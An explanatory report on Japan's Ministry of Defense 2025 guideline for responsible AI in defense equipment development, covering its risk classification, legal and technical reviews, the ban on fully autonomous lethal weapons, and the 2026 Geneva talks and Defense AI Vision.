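# Japan's Ministry of Defense guideline on responsible AI in defense equipment research and development

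## What is the Guideline, and why did the ministry write it?

The *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development of AI-Equipped Defense Systems* is the Japanese Ministry of Defense's first set of rules for developing military equipment that uses artificial intelligence. The ministry published version 1 in June 2025. Under the guideline, project staff sort each project by risk and put the riskier ones through a legal and policy review and a technical review. They are not allowed to develop lethal weapons that work entirely without human involvement.

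The rules mainly affect the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment, and the companies that work with it. The ministry's short English summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), gives four examples of the projects covered: an uncrewed combat support vessel, a long-endurance underwater vehicle, a system of unmanned ground vehicles, and AI for unmanned aircraft. Tasks can vary widely within one project. In the summary's drawing of the ground vehicle system, some vehicles keep watch or carry supplies and patients, while others destroy the enemy's unmanned vehicles.

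### The law of war and the talks on autonomous weapons

The Guideline draws on two bodies of international discussion. The older is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage, and take precautions to spare civilians. It also forbids weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. Japan holds that these principles apply to every weapon, including those that use AI.

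The newer discussion concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which governments have never agreed on how to define. The lawyer 有本 (2025), in *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*, reports that Japan describes them as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator.

States discuss rules for LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Informal talks began in 2014, a year after civil society groups launched a campaign against "killer robots", and a group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the states adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies in full to LAWS and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Binding rules have been much harder to agree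 on, because the CCW works by consensus and a few reluctant states can hold up the rest. According to 有本, this led the General Assembly to adopt a resolution in December 2023 asking the UN Secretary-General for a report on LAWS. In 2024 the Secretary-General called for a binding instrument by 2026. Japan submitted its own paper in May 2024, and the ministry later based the Guideline's legal and policy test on it.

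States will miss the 2026 date. At a CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), and the conference settled for further work on an "instrument" whose legal status remains open. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported that this work will run until 2028 (2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). Japan therefore had no treaty on LAWS to implement when it wrote its rules, and it is unlikely to have one soon.

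### The 2024 basic policy

The Guideline grew directly out of the ministry's first policy on using AI, 防衛省 (2024), which was issued in Japanese in July 2024 and is called the "AI Strategy" in the Guideline's English translation. The policy started from two problems that the National Defense Strategy of December 2022 had already named. The first was that warfare was changing, and Japan's defense would depend on whether its forces could adapt. The policy pointed to American plans to use AI in command systems and to China's work on AI-equipped unmanned systems. The second was that Japan's population was shrinking and ageing, so the Self-Defense Forces had to get more out of fewer people. A ministry briefing of June 2026, *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), called a reduction in personnel "unavoidable" in the medium to long term.

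In *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), a commentary published by the Singapore research school RSIS, ministry official Tomida Haruka acknowledges that the United States, Britain and France published defense AI policies several years before Japan. Writing in a personal capacity, she nevertheless considers the timing logical because the ministry already had AI projects under way, civilian ministries had just issued guidelines for business, and the use of AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine and Gaza had brought the subject to the attention of the public and the Diet, Japan's parliament. She thinks a published policy could calm unnecessary fears by showing that the ministry recognized the risks.

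The policy names seven areas in which the ministry wants to concentrate its use of AI:

- detecting and identifying targets;
- collecting and analyzing information;
- command and control, including proposals for a commander's next move;
- logistics, such as forecasting repairs and demand for parts;
- unmanned equipment;
- cybersecurity;
- office work.

The ministry also encouraged staff to try AI outside this list if it could solve a real problem. But the 2024 basic policy sets four conditions for a task to suit AI: people must have already identified the problem, something must be able to count as a correct answer, one of AI's known functions must fit, and there must be enough good data to learn from. Under the policy, AI supports human judgment, and humans have to stay involved.

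Developing AI equipment posed its own problems, because a machine-learning system loses accuracy when the data it handles in use differ from its training data. The ministry also has far less military data than civilian developers have civilian data. The policy therefore recommended methods from civilian software, such as early trials with the eventual users and continued improvement after a system enters service. It also promised separate guidelines for research and development, to put Japan's international commitments into practice. Japan had said it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in November 2023 it had joined the US-led declaration on military AI described below.

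In April 2024 two civilian ministries issued the *AI Guidelines for Business*, a non-binding document on matters such as safety, fairness and transparency. The defense ministry used it as one reference but noted that not all of it would suit the military. The ministry issued the promised rules eleven months after the policy.

### Two aims, one of them promotion

Defense Minister Nakatani announced the Guideline on 6 June 2025. According to the ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), it has two objectives. The first is to manage risk properly across all of the ministry's research and development programs. The second is to provide predictability for businesses that want to take part, which Nakatani expected to increase the use of AI in equipment.

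The first aim rests on how machine learning differs from older software. Engineers do not write a machine learning system's rules; the system derives them from data. Skewed data can therefore produce skewed or mistaken judgments, and even the developers may be unable to reconstruct how the system reached a given output. The Guideline also lists unexpected behavior and ethical problems as risks. But the ministry also sees military value in autonomy that keeps humans involved, because it can reduce human error and save labor.

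The second aim is as much commercial as military. A company deciding whether to join a project wants to know which concepts the ministry will reject and what it will ask about data, testing and safety. The published criteria allow the company to judge this before it commits money and engineers. Four months earlier, Tomida had argued that reluctance to use AI is itself a strategic disadvantage where safety concerns are reasonably manageable, and that guidelines could lower the barriers for private firms by specifying what technology and safety measures the ministry requires.

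The Guideline is meant to promote military AI as well as to restrain it. In its English summary, the ministry states that one purpose of the whole approach is to "further promote the use and application of AI".

### The foreign models

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the most important foreign document that the ministry discusses. Forty-six states, including Japan, had joined by November 2023, and 58 had by December 2024. The declaration has no legal force, but it sets out fairly specific measures for its members. They should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences, and work to minimize unintended bias. Developers should document their methods and data so that defense staff can audit them. Users should get enough training to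 resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. States should also test systems throughout their working lives and be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

These measures are addressed to governments, and a project engineer could do little with most of them. The Guideline applies them to individual projects. For example, the declaration's measures include that states should minimize bias, and the Japanese reviewers check whether a project has set fairness requirements for its dataset and has a way to correct faults.

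The ministry also looked at other countries' approaches. The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and in 2022 adopted a plan for carrying them out. In 2021 a French military ethics committee issued an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, and in 2022 Britain published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. According to the Guideline, the French and British ministries both stress human judgment and oppose developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ministry mentions, more briefly, an initiative on responsible military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea, whose outcome document Japan supported.

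Of the foreign work that Japan drew on, that of the United States is the most practical. An appendix to the Guideline shows project staff how they might check the technical requirements with the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of mostly open-source tools that the US Department of Defense publishes. Japan's stated position on full autonomy is close to the one the ministry attributes to France and Britain.

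### Legal standing and scope

In the Japanese original, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*, the ministry describes the Guideline as guidance that the people who plan and carry out projects should comply with. The English text is a provisional translation. The Guideline leaves room to design each project flexibly. It is not a statute and contains no penalties, but it restates the ministry's existing duty to follow international humanitarian law and Japanese domestic law.

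Japan usually handles AI this way. It promotes AI safety mainly through soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Even the national AI Act, in full effect since September 2025, led to another guideline that encourages voluntary efforts.

The Guideline defines AI as software that uses machine learning, which excludes programs that follow rules written by people. The ministry had explained this choice in the 2024 basic policy by noting that machine learning can handle more complex tasks than the older programs but brings problems of bias and data management that those programs did not have.

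The Guideline also covers only part of a system's life, from the first concept to the end of research and development. Reviewers consider how a system will operate, but the Guideline does not govern how the forces later use it. It applies mainly to projects that build prototypes. The English version uses "primarily" for this limit, while the Japanese text uses 原則として ("in principle"), which reads more like a general rule with exceptions.

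The ministry said it would consider each project already under way in June 2025 individually, in light of the Guideline's intent and how far the work had progressed. Two of the four projects in its summary had already started by then. Work on the combat support vessel runs from fiscal 2024 to 2030, and the program on AI for unmanned aircraft runs from fiscal 2022 to 2027.

### The Guideline in December 2026

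The ministry calls the Guideline a living document and plans to update it because, it says, AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and procedures. Eighteen months after publication, version 1 still appears to be the current text. The Japan AI Safety Institute listed the Guideline in March 2026 without noting a later version, although it recorded new versions of several civilian guidelines. The ministry left the details of the review procedures and the reviewing bodies to separate rules. No such rules had appeared publicly by early December 2026, though the ministry may have adopted them internally.

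In November 2026 the ministry revised the 2024 basic policy, which sits above the Guideline, and named the new version the Defense AI Vision, according to The Straits Times's *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The Vision relies on "related rules" to ensure that AI-equipped systems comply with the law and are used responsibly, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026). That article is detailed but doesn't mention a new version of the Guideline.

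## How is a project classified and reviewed?

The answer to a single question determines whether a project has to go through the legal and policy review and the technical review.

Two hypothetical projects show how this works. One is an armed uncrewed boat whose AI identifies targets from camera and radar data, while an operator on shore approves every shot. The other is an unarmed supply vehicle whose AI only steers. They resemble real ministry projects, the combat support vessel and the supply-carrying ground vehicles, but the details here are invented.

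### The sorting question

Japan's Ministry of Defense classifies a project by whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability. It applies this test to the whole system that the equipment belongs to, so the equipment itself does not have to carry a weapon to meet it. If the output has no such effect, the equipment is low-risk and skips both the legal and policy review and the technical review. Otherwise, the project goes to the legal and policy review first. If it fails, the ministry cancels it. If it passes, it is classified as high-risk and goes on to the technical review.

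The supply vehicle is low-risk because it has no weapon for the steering AI to affect. The boat has to go to review because its AI picks out possible targets for the gun, even though an operator approves each shot.

Some press coverage misread how the guideline separates high-risk from low-risk weapons. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, which cites the Asahi and Yomiuri newspapers, described high-risk weapons as those in which AI can identify a target and attack it immediately, and low-risk weapons as those in which human judgment plays a part in the attack. Under that test, the boat would be low-risk, and nobody outside the project office would have to examine it. The test also fits badly with the rest of the procedure. Weapons that attack on their own are the most likely to fail the legal and policy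 review, under the ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons (Requirement A-2). Few would be left for the technical review, which begins with what the operator can control.

The Defense Post's *Japan Sets Hard Line on Military AI* came closer, reporting that the high-risk label depends on how much AI shapes a weapon's destructive power, but the ministry's test is a yes-or-no question. The article and the ministry's own summary slides both put the label before the legal review. In the full text, a project is labeled high-risk only after it passes that review, so the ministry has already decided that it may develop any equipment with the label.

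The ministry judges a project's risk by whether the equipment needs close management in light of the international debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), not by how likely it is to hurt someone. A supply vehicle weighing several tonnes would be low-risk even though it could run over a soldier.

Cases between the boat and the supply vehicle are harder to classify because the Guideline does not define "affects" or specify how far a "system" extends. Command software is an obvious example. Japan's Defense Science and Technology Board (2026), which advises the ministry, describes an American product, Anduril's Lattice, that proposes targets and passes the resulting decisions to weapons. The board wants Japan to treat the Guideline as a precondition for designing its own AI-equipped command systems, and to revise it with experience. A Japanese equivalent of Lattice would not fire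 anything itself, but its proposals would influence what other equipment fired at, so on a natural reading it should go to review. It is much less clear whether a program that only sorts intelligence reports should go to review when some of those reports later inform a strike.

The Guideline also does not specify which person or office classifies a project. This is a significant gap because low-risk projects skip both reviews, though the unpublished rules on procedure may fill it.

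### Self-assessment for low-risk systems

A low-risk project must still meet Requirement B, the list of seven technical tests, but the project office checks its own work. It does this at progress meetings and similar occasions, much as it managed risk before the Guideline. The ministry's English slides call this "basic" risk management, but the word in its Japanese slides, 軽微な, is closer to "slight".

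The staff developing the supply vehicle would therefore ask themselves whether the training data included snow and mud, and whether the vehicle would stop if the steering AI failed. They would not need to defend their answers before a review body or get a formal finding under Requirement A, although the last technical test, B-7, covers compliance with law.

This is a light burden, and probably a sensible one for a vehicle that carries rations, but the arrangement depends on the original classification staying correct. If the army later wanted to mount a gun on the vehicle and use the same AI to aim it, the reason for skipping the reviews would no longer apply. The Guideline has no explicit rule on reclassifying a project when its design changes.

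### The legal and policy review

The boat's first review takes place before the project starts. Only a concept exists at this point, so the reviewers examine the boat's intended functions and how the forces expect to use it.

The reviewing body is a meeting that makes overall decisions on AI-equipped systems, and the project office must answer to it. Its members must include legal experts and the offices responsible for legal questions. Summary slides from Japan's Ministry of Defense label both the reviewers and the project manager as government. Ministry officials therefore screen the ministry's own projects, which The Japan Times called a challenge for objectivity.

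The reviewers apply two tests, A-1 on legal compliance and A-2 on human involvement. A-1 would apply even to a weapon without AI, but the ministry included it because compliance with humanitarian law has been a central issue in the debate on weapons that use new technology. Based on the main rules of that law, the reviewers ask whether the concept includes measures against unnecessary suffering and against excessive civilian harm (proportionality), whether the equipment can attack only military targets (distinction), and whether the concept allows for precautions at every stage, from selecting a target to carrying out the attack. They also ask about compliance with other international law and with domestic law.

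For the boat, the question about suffering depends mostly on the ammunition and hardly on the AI. The AI matters most for distinction, where the project office would have to explain how the boat will tell a patrol craft from a trawler, including at night and in bad weather. On proportionality, the office might propose that the system warn the operator whenever a ferry is near the target. On precaution, it might give the operator time to look again and call off the shot.

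How demanding A-1 is depends partly on whether one reads it in English or Japanese. The English translation excludes a project that is "non-compliant" with law. The Japanese original has 遵守が確保できないものでないこと, roughly "not something for which compliance cannot be ensured". The Japanese should carry more weight because it is the original.

The Japanese version excludes more concepts than the English one, which excludes only those that reviewers find would break the law. The Japanese wording also excludes a concept if there is no way to ensure that the forces can use the equipment lawfully. For example, if the boat's developers had no method for keeping the AI from confusing trawlers with patrol craft, reviewers would have good grounds to reject the plan, even though nothing in it called for attacking fishermen.

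Even so, the double negative is weaker than a plain requirement to ensure compliance. The project office does not have to prove that every future use will be lawful, which it could hardly do before a prototype exists. The Japanese wording of the distinction question is similarly limited, asking whether the concept makes it *possible* to attack only military targets. Some other questions are firmer because they ask whether the concept already includes particular measures. Overall, A-1 should stop a concept that has no credible route to lawful use. A concept with a plausible plan will probably pass, and the technical reviewers will then have to find out whether the plan works.

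If the reviewers find the project ineligible, the ministry cancels it at that point. The Guideline does not mention appeals, and it neither provides for nor forbids the project office resubmitting with a revised design.

### The technical review

If the boat passes, it is then a high-risk system, and a second body takes over, made up of ministry personnel with specialist knowledge of AI. They may need advanced knowledge of safety and quality control, so they seek the opinions of outside experts "as necessary". The slides show these experts as coming from the private sector and giving their opinions to the meeting without being members of it.

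The reviewers must establish whether the prototype has the functions it needs to keep satisfying Requirement A once the forces deploy it, and whether the project has taken suitable measures to reduce risk. The technical review partly continues the legal one, because engineers have to build and test what the project promised in its concept, such as the boat's ability to distinguish trawlers from patrol craft.

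The Guideline gives four milestones for the review: before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operation. It does not specify which questions belong to which milestone. For the boat, the early reviews could cover where the training images will come from and what the operator's screen will show. By the later reviews, the reviewers would also have test results. The ministry also wants Requirement A to continue to be confirmed at the milestones, but it does not state whether the legal experts return for this.

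B-1 and B-2 cover the operator's responsibility and understanding. The table lists the other five tests, with invented examples of what each could mean for the two projects. The supply vehicle project's own staff would work through the same list in their self-assessment.

| Test | What the criteria ask | Armed boat | Supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-3, fairness | Are there fairness requirements for the dataset? Is the model's bias within an acceptable level, and is there a way to correct faults? | Does the AI mistake one region's fishing boats for military craft more often than another's? | Does the AI detect people equally well whatever they are wearing? |
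| B-4, verifiability and transparency | Can someone later check the data, methods and algorithms? Who in the development organization, companies included, is accountable? | Can staff trace which images taught the AI to recognize a patrol craft? | Can engineers trace a steering fault to its cause? |
| B-5, reliability and validity | Do the tests use varied metrics and realistic data? Does connected equipment stay reliable? Is the AI secure and easy to maintain? | Does identification still work in fog, and when an enemy tries to deceive it? | Does steering still work on mud without upsetting the brakes? |
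| B-6, safety | Is there a mechanism to reduce malfunctions and serious accidents? | Does the gun lock if the AI fails? | Does the vehicle stop if the AI fails? |
| B-7, law | Has the project considered measures to keep operation within the law and internal rules? | Does the design keep the boat within the rules on when it may fire? | Does the design keep the vehicle within traffic law? |

B-4 would require a company that trains the boat's AI to document its data and algorithms well enough for someone to verify them later. The project would also have to name a person accountable for the work. The documentation requirement could be awkward for a firm that treats its training data as a trade secret.

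The criteria set no numerical thresholds, so the project and its reviewers must decide, for example, how much bias is acceptable. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since no single error rate would suit both a gunboat and a mine-hunting submarine. For realistic datasets, security and legal compliance in operation, the criteria require only that the project has *considered* the matter. Depending on how strict they are, reviewers could insist on evidence or accept a paragraph in a planning document.

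The consequences of failing the technical review are also less clear than those of failing the legal and policy review. The Guideline has no rule that cancels a project after a poor technical review. The ministry has an opportunity to hold a project back, because the reviews come just before it approves a design or begins tests, but the Guideline does not require it to do so.

### What the American toolkit adds

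The appendix on the US Responsible AI Toolkit gives more concrete help, matching fourteen tools to parts of Requirement B. The ministry offers the tools as reference information, so a project can meet the requirement without them. They are not compulsory in the US toolkit either. For example, the toolkit includes the US Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, which is voluntary.

Staff could use three of the tools to take measurements on the boat. EQUI(NE2) gives each prediction two scores, one for the model's confidence and an outlier score for how unusual the input is compared with the data the model normally handles. If the boat met a type of vessel that was missing from its training images, developers could take a high outlier score as a warning not to trust the identification. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox generates attacks on a model and calculates how often they succeed.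 An attacker might alter an object's appearance so that the AI misidentifies it, or corrupt the training data. Alibi Detect checks for drift, a growing difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. It would also suit the supply vehicle if engineers trained the AI in summer and the army drove the vehicle in winter.

The appendix also lists aspects of performance that the US Department of Defense recommends testing, to make B-5's request for varied metrics more concrete. They include accuracy, processing speed, recovery of functions, resistance to noise and attack, and whether the training data represent the environment in which the system will operate. A boat whose AI identified 99 percent of vessels correctly in calm weather could still do badly on several of the other measures.

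Some of the tools in the appendix are poorly suited to weapons. Two of those listed for fairness come from civilian work on discrimination by attributes such as race and gender, which is seldom the main problem in classifying ships. The What-If Tool is more useful here because it lets developers compare a model's performance across subsets of the data, such as small boats and large ones. The appendix lists no tools for B-1 or B-7. Software cannot determine whether the project has given the operator the right responsibilities or whether a planned use is lawful.

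### Handing the system to the forces

The ministry advises ATLA to work from the concept stage with the military units that will use the equipment, supply its data and maintain it. The units can then try out prototypes and report problems, and the developers can improve the equipment and send it back for another trial. The ministry calls this cycle "effective" but does not require it. Once testing has reduced the risks to a level the units can manage, the units become responsible for managing them.

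An AI system can change after that point, particularly if the forces retrain it on new data, so the boat's AI might no longer behave like the version the reviewers examined. The appendix to the Japanese text quotes a B-5 question on whether the project has considered the effects of retraining during operation, but the list of criteria contains no such question. The quotation is probably left over from an earlier draft, and the English translation does not include it.

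According to 日本時事新聞, the Defense AI Vision of November 2026 calls for monitoring after deployment, regular reassessment, checks whenever the software changes and, where necessary, a return to an earlier version.

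## What must humans control, and which weapons are ruled out?

Three of the Guideline's tests deal with human control. B-1 and B-2 concern the operator, and A-2 bans fully autonomous lethal weapons. Both A-2 and B-1 depend heavily on the word "appropriate", which the ministry does not define.

### What the operator must be able to do

Under B-1, Japan's Ministry of Defense asks whether the operator can step in and exercise control at an appropriate time and to an appropriate degree. The project must also define the roles of the AI and the operator, and the operator's responsibility.

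The armed boat from the previous section may not pass, even though an operator approves every shot. If the target appears on the screen two seconds before the chance to fire ends, the operator can do little except agree. Reviewers would need to know how long the operator has to decide, what the screen shows, and how many boats the operator is watching.

Responsibility is harder to assign. If the AI labels a trawler as a patrol craft and the operator approves the shot based on a blurred image, the fault could lie with the operator, with the commander who sent the boat out in fog, or with developers who trained the AI on too few trawlers. B-1 covers only the operator's responsibility, and B-4 covers accountability inside the development organization. Only A-2 covers the commander, through its reference to the chain of command.

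Under B-2, the design should let operators become proficient in using the AI and understand its behavior and performance limits. It should also include measures against relying on the AI too much and a mechanism for improving the system when operators notice a malfunction.

To check this, the ministry suggests a nine-item American test of how far people trust a system, with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations". A high score can reflect misplaced trust. An operator who trusts the boat's AI completely, but is wrong about how well it sees in fog, has the problem that B-2 is supposed to prevent. The project would have to compare the operators' trust with the AI's actual record.

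The requirement on malfunctions is oddly worded, because a crew at sea cannot retrain a neural network. According to the appendix, it covers faults that operators discover only in real use. The mechanism would probably be a way to report the fault and get it fixed while the crew worked without the AI. Neither B-1 nor B-2 expressly requires an off switch, but it would be hard to demonstrate "appropriate control" without one.

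### The 2024 paper behind the ban

A-2 comes from Japan's May 2024 paper on LAWS. According to a January 2025 summary by Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, the paper names two kinds of autonomous weapon that no country should develop or use:

- weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law;
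- fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement, without an appropriate level of human judgment or a way to ensure that they operate within a responsible human chain of command.

The ministry turned the first item into part of A-1 and the second into A-2. It therefore holds its own projects to the limits Japan proposed for everyone.

The paper allows a great deal of autonomy. Japan would permit autonomous weapons that keep humans involved, provided that their users can comply with humanitarian law, and it supports whatever restrictions are necessary to ensure that compliance. The paper does not require a human to approve each attack. To use a weapon as they intend, commanders and operators must have enough information about it and be able to exercise an appropriate level of judgment.

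Japan also wants states to organize command so that responsibility is clear and humans can be held accountable for what a machine does. The precautions it considers especially important include monitoring any system that updates itself through learning, building in safeguards against unintended results, and training people to use AI. B-1 and B-2 have much the same aims within a single project.

Requirement A-1 restates law that already binds Japan, so the ministry could not remove that obligation by editing the Guideline. A-2 goes further than existing law. No treaty bans fully autonomous weapons as such, so one that reliably spared civilians might be lawful and still fail A-2. The ministry describes A-2 as Japan's "current policy stance", formed with humanitarian law in mind, and will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should rely on.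 That wording allows the ministry to loosen A-2 as well as tighten it. Because the Guideline is not a statute, neither change would need a vote in the Diet.

### Reading A-2 phrase by phrase

A-2 rules out any "autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates completely without human involvement". An explanatory sentence adds the conditions about human judgment and the chain of command.

**"Lethal force."** The Guideline does not define lethality, and its sorting question uses a wider term, "destructive capability". A robot that targets only enemy drones would have destructive capability and would go to review, but A-2 might not cover it even if nobody controlled it. Its developers would still have to satisfy B-1. It is less clear whether A-2 would cover a weapon that aims at vehicles and may kill the people inside.

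Taken literally, the phrase "completely without human involvement" excludes almost no weapons, because somebody always builds a weapon, orders its use and sends it out. The Japanese summary of the 2024 paper has a slightly different emphasis. It uses the phrase 人間の関与が及ばない, roughly "which human involvement does not reach", and its word for "completely" is part of "fully autonomous". The English could be read to mean that any human contribution, at any stage, is enough, whereas the Japanese raises the question of whether people can still influence the weapon while it operates.

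**"An appropriate level of human judgment."** The Guideline sets no minimum time for a decision, does not list decisions that a human must make and does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise. The phrase closely resembles wording in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. On the Japanese side, the 2024 paper comes closest to defining the phrase when it describes users who understand the weapon and can use it as they intended.

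Some flexibility is reasonable, because a crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to decide, while an officer planning a strike on a building may have days. But neither a project office nor a company deciding whether to bid can tell from the published text how much human judgment is required.

Most weapons would meet the condition of **"a responsible chain of human command and control"**, because armed forces normally use weapons under orders. A swarm that gave itself new missions without consulting any officer would fail it, as would a weapon that kept attacking after its commander had called off the operation.

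The English explanatory sentence uses "and" to join the lack of human judgment to the lack of a chain of command. Read strictly, this means a weapon escapes the ban if it has either one. A general's order to launch would then be enough, however little anyone knew about what the weapon would attack. The review questions are stricter. Reviewers ask whether the concept allows for an appropriate level of human judgment *and* ensures operation within the chain of command, so a concept that lacks either should get a "no". They then ask separately whether the weapon operates completely without human involvement. The Guideline does not explain what happens if the answers conflict. The stricter reading makes more sense, since otherwise the question about judgment would rarely affect the result.

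### A munition that picks its own target

The hardest case for A-2 is a weapon that a human launches without choosing a specific target. For example, an officer might send a flying munition over an area of sea ten kilometres square. It searches for thirty minutes for warships of a certain class and dives into the first vessel that its AI recognizes as one. Nobody approves the strike or can call the munition back.

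By most definitions this is an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense defines one as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition and stresses that the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen. In September 2026 the CCW expert group adopted its own description. According to 日本時事新聞, it excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide its specific target and timing. That exclusion does not apply here because the officer has decided neither the specific target nor the timing.

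| Whose test | Is the munition an autonomous weapon? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | Yes | The department may develop it, usually after a senior review, if the design allows appropriate human judgment |
| Red Cross | Yes | States should ban it if it targets people or behaves unpredictably, and otherwise restrict it |
| CCW expert group | Yes | States should limit its targets, duration and area |
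| Japan's 2024 description of LAWS | Yes | Japan would ban it only if it is also beyond human involvement |
| A-2 | Open to argument | The ministry cancels the project if it fails |

Japan describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) broadly but bans only some of them. The munition fits that description because it finds and attacks a target by itself after launch. Whether it fails A-2 depends on how much the officer's decision at launch counts.

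A project office defending the munition would argue that people used their judgment to set every important limit. The officer chose the area, the time and the type of ship, and could have checked beforehand that no civilian vessels were nearby. A commander gave the order and would be accountable for the result. If the munition sinks a warship of the right class in the right place, the officer has used it as intended, as Japan's 2024 paper calls for. Navies have also long laid mines that attack whatever ship sets them off, without anyone deciding at that moment.

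A reviewer could reply that it should be rejected because the officer assessed only an area of sea, not the ship itself. In half an hour, a ferry may enter the area or the warship's crew may try to surrender. The officer would not know and could not intervene, so the weapon would no longer have human involvement in the Japanese sense. The comparison with mines is also weak. A-2 sets a policy for new AI projects, and the fact that mines are an older weapon does not make their level of human judgment appropriate.

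The munition as described would probably pass, because "completely" is a strong word and tight limits on place, time and target reflect real judgment. The case gets much weaker as those limits loosen. If the munition searched for a whole day along a busy coast, the officer would know little at launch about conditions at the moment of attack, and reviewers could reasonably find the level of judgment inadequate. A radio link for calling off the attack would strengthen the project's case considerably, both here and under B-1. But the link can fail or be jammed, so reviewers would also have to ask what the munition does when it loses contact.

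The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. A-2 has no such rule, so a munition that searched for soldiers would raise the same question about human judgment as one that searched for warships. The anti-personnel munition would be much harder to justify under A-1, however, because it would have to tell fighters from civilians.

### The Geneva talks and Japan's position

The ministry may revise A-2 in response to international discussions, and the CCW review conference of November 2026 could have given it a reason to do so. The conference produced no new ban, but it did advance the expert group's work. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group previously had only to assemble elements for a text. It must now write the text itself, meeting for ten days a year, and recommend in 2028 whether the text should be legally binding.

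Governments had arrived with incompatible plans. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted a draft of a new protocol in 2027. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5 to urge the CCW's members to move on to negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five opposed, and a majority cannot force a decision under the CCW.

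Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

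Japan took part, but 日本時事新聞 could not confirm from the published documents what Japan said. In 2024, Japan asked for "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, and argued that rules would work only if the major powers and technologically advanced states agreed to them. In a working paper for the 2025 CCW meeting, Japan described the expert group's role as vital. The Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament has also called the group the most appropriate venue for clarifying rules on LAWS. Judging by those statements, the outcome suits Japan fairly well, because the talks stay in its preferred forum and nobody has yet committed to a treaty.

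The conference endorsed the elements that the expert group had adopted in September, which are more concrete than A-2. They call on states to limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the geographical area, and to ensure where feasible that people can stop or disable the weapon. The ministry could use them to explain what an "appropriate level" of judgment means without waiting for 2028. Discussion of the munition would then be about specific limits in kilometres and minutes instead of the meaning of a vague phrase.

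### What the Defense AI Vision adds

The ministry published its Defense AI Vision on 27 November 2026, a week after the conference. The 2024 basic policy stated that "human involvement must be ensured". The Straits Times described the new wording, "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", as stronger language on human oversight.

The Vision is also more specific about what humans do. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, people set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise its operation, and have the means to intervene when necessary. Users and supervisors should be trained to avoid automation bias and should check the AI's proposals against other information. In command systems, AI should organize information and narrow down the options. It should also show, as far as possible, the assumptions and data behind a proposal, how certain it is, and what its limits are. These are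 useful additions to B-2, which calls for measures against over-reliance but doesn't specify any.

But stronger language about responsibility does not necessarily mean closer control of each action. The ministry wants people to define the AI's task in advance and supervise it according to its use and risk, rather than merely check its output. This makes sense for software agents that carry out long chains of work, because nobody could usefully check every step. For weapons, it could allow an operator to set the limits and watch while the AI chooses targets. The munition without a radio link would fit the Vision badly because nobody could intervene after launch, but with a reliable link it would fit quite well, even though nobody approved the strike.

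The Vision only repeats Japan's statement that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Guideline is firmer, because the ministry cancels a project that fails A-2. But the Vision is broader, because its principles on human control cover operations as well as development. It leaves the practical details, including where in a mission supervision takes place, to an implementation plan that the ministry has not yet written.

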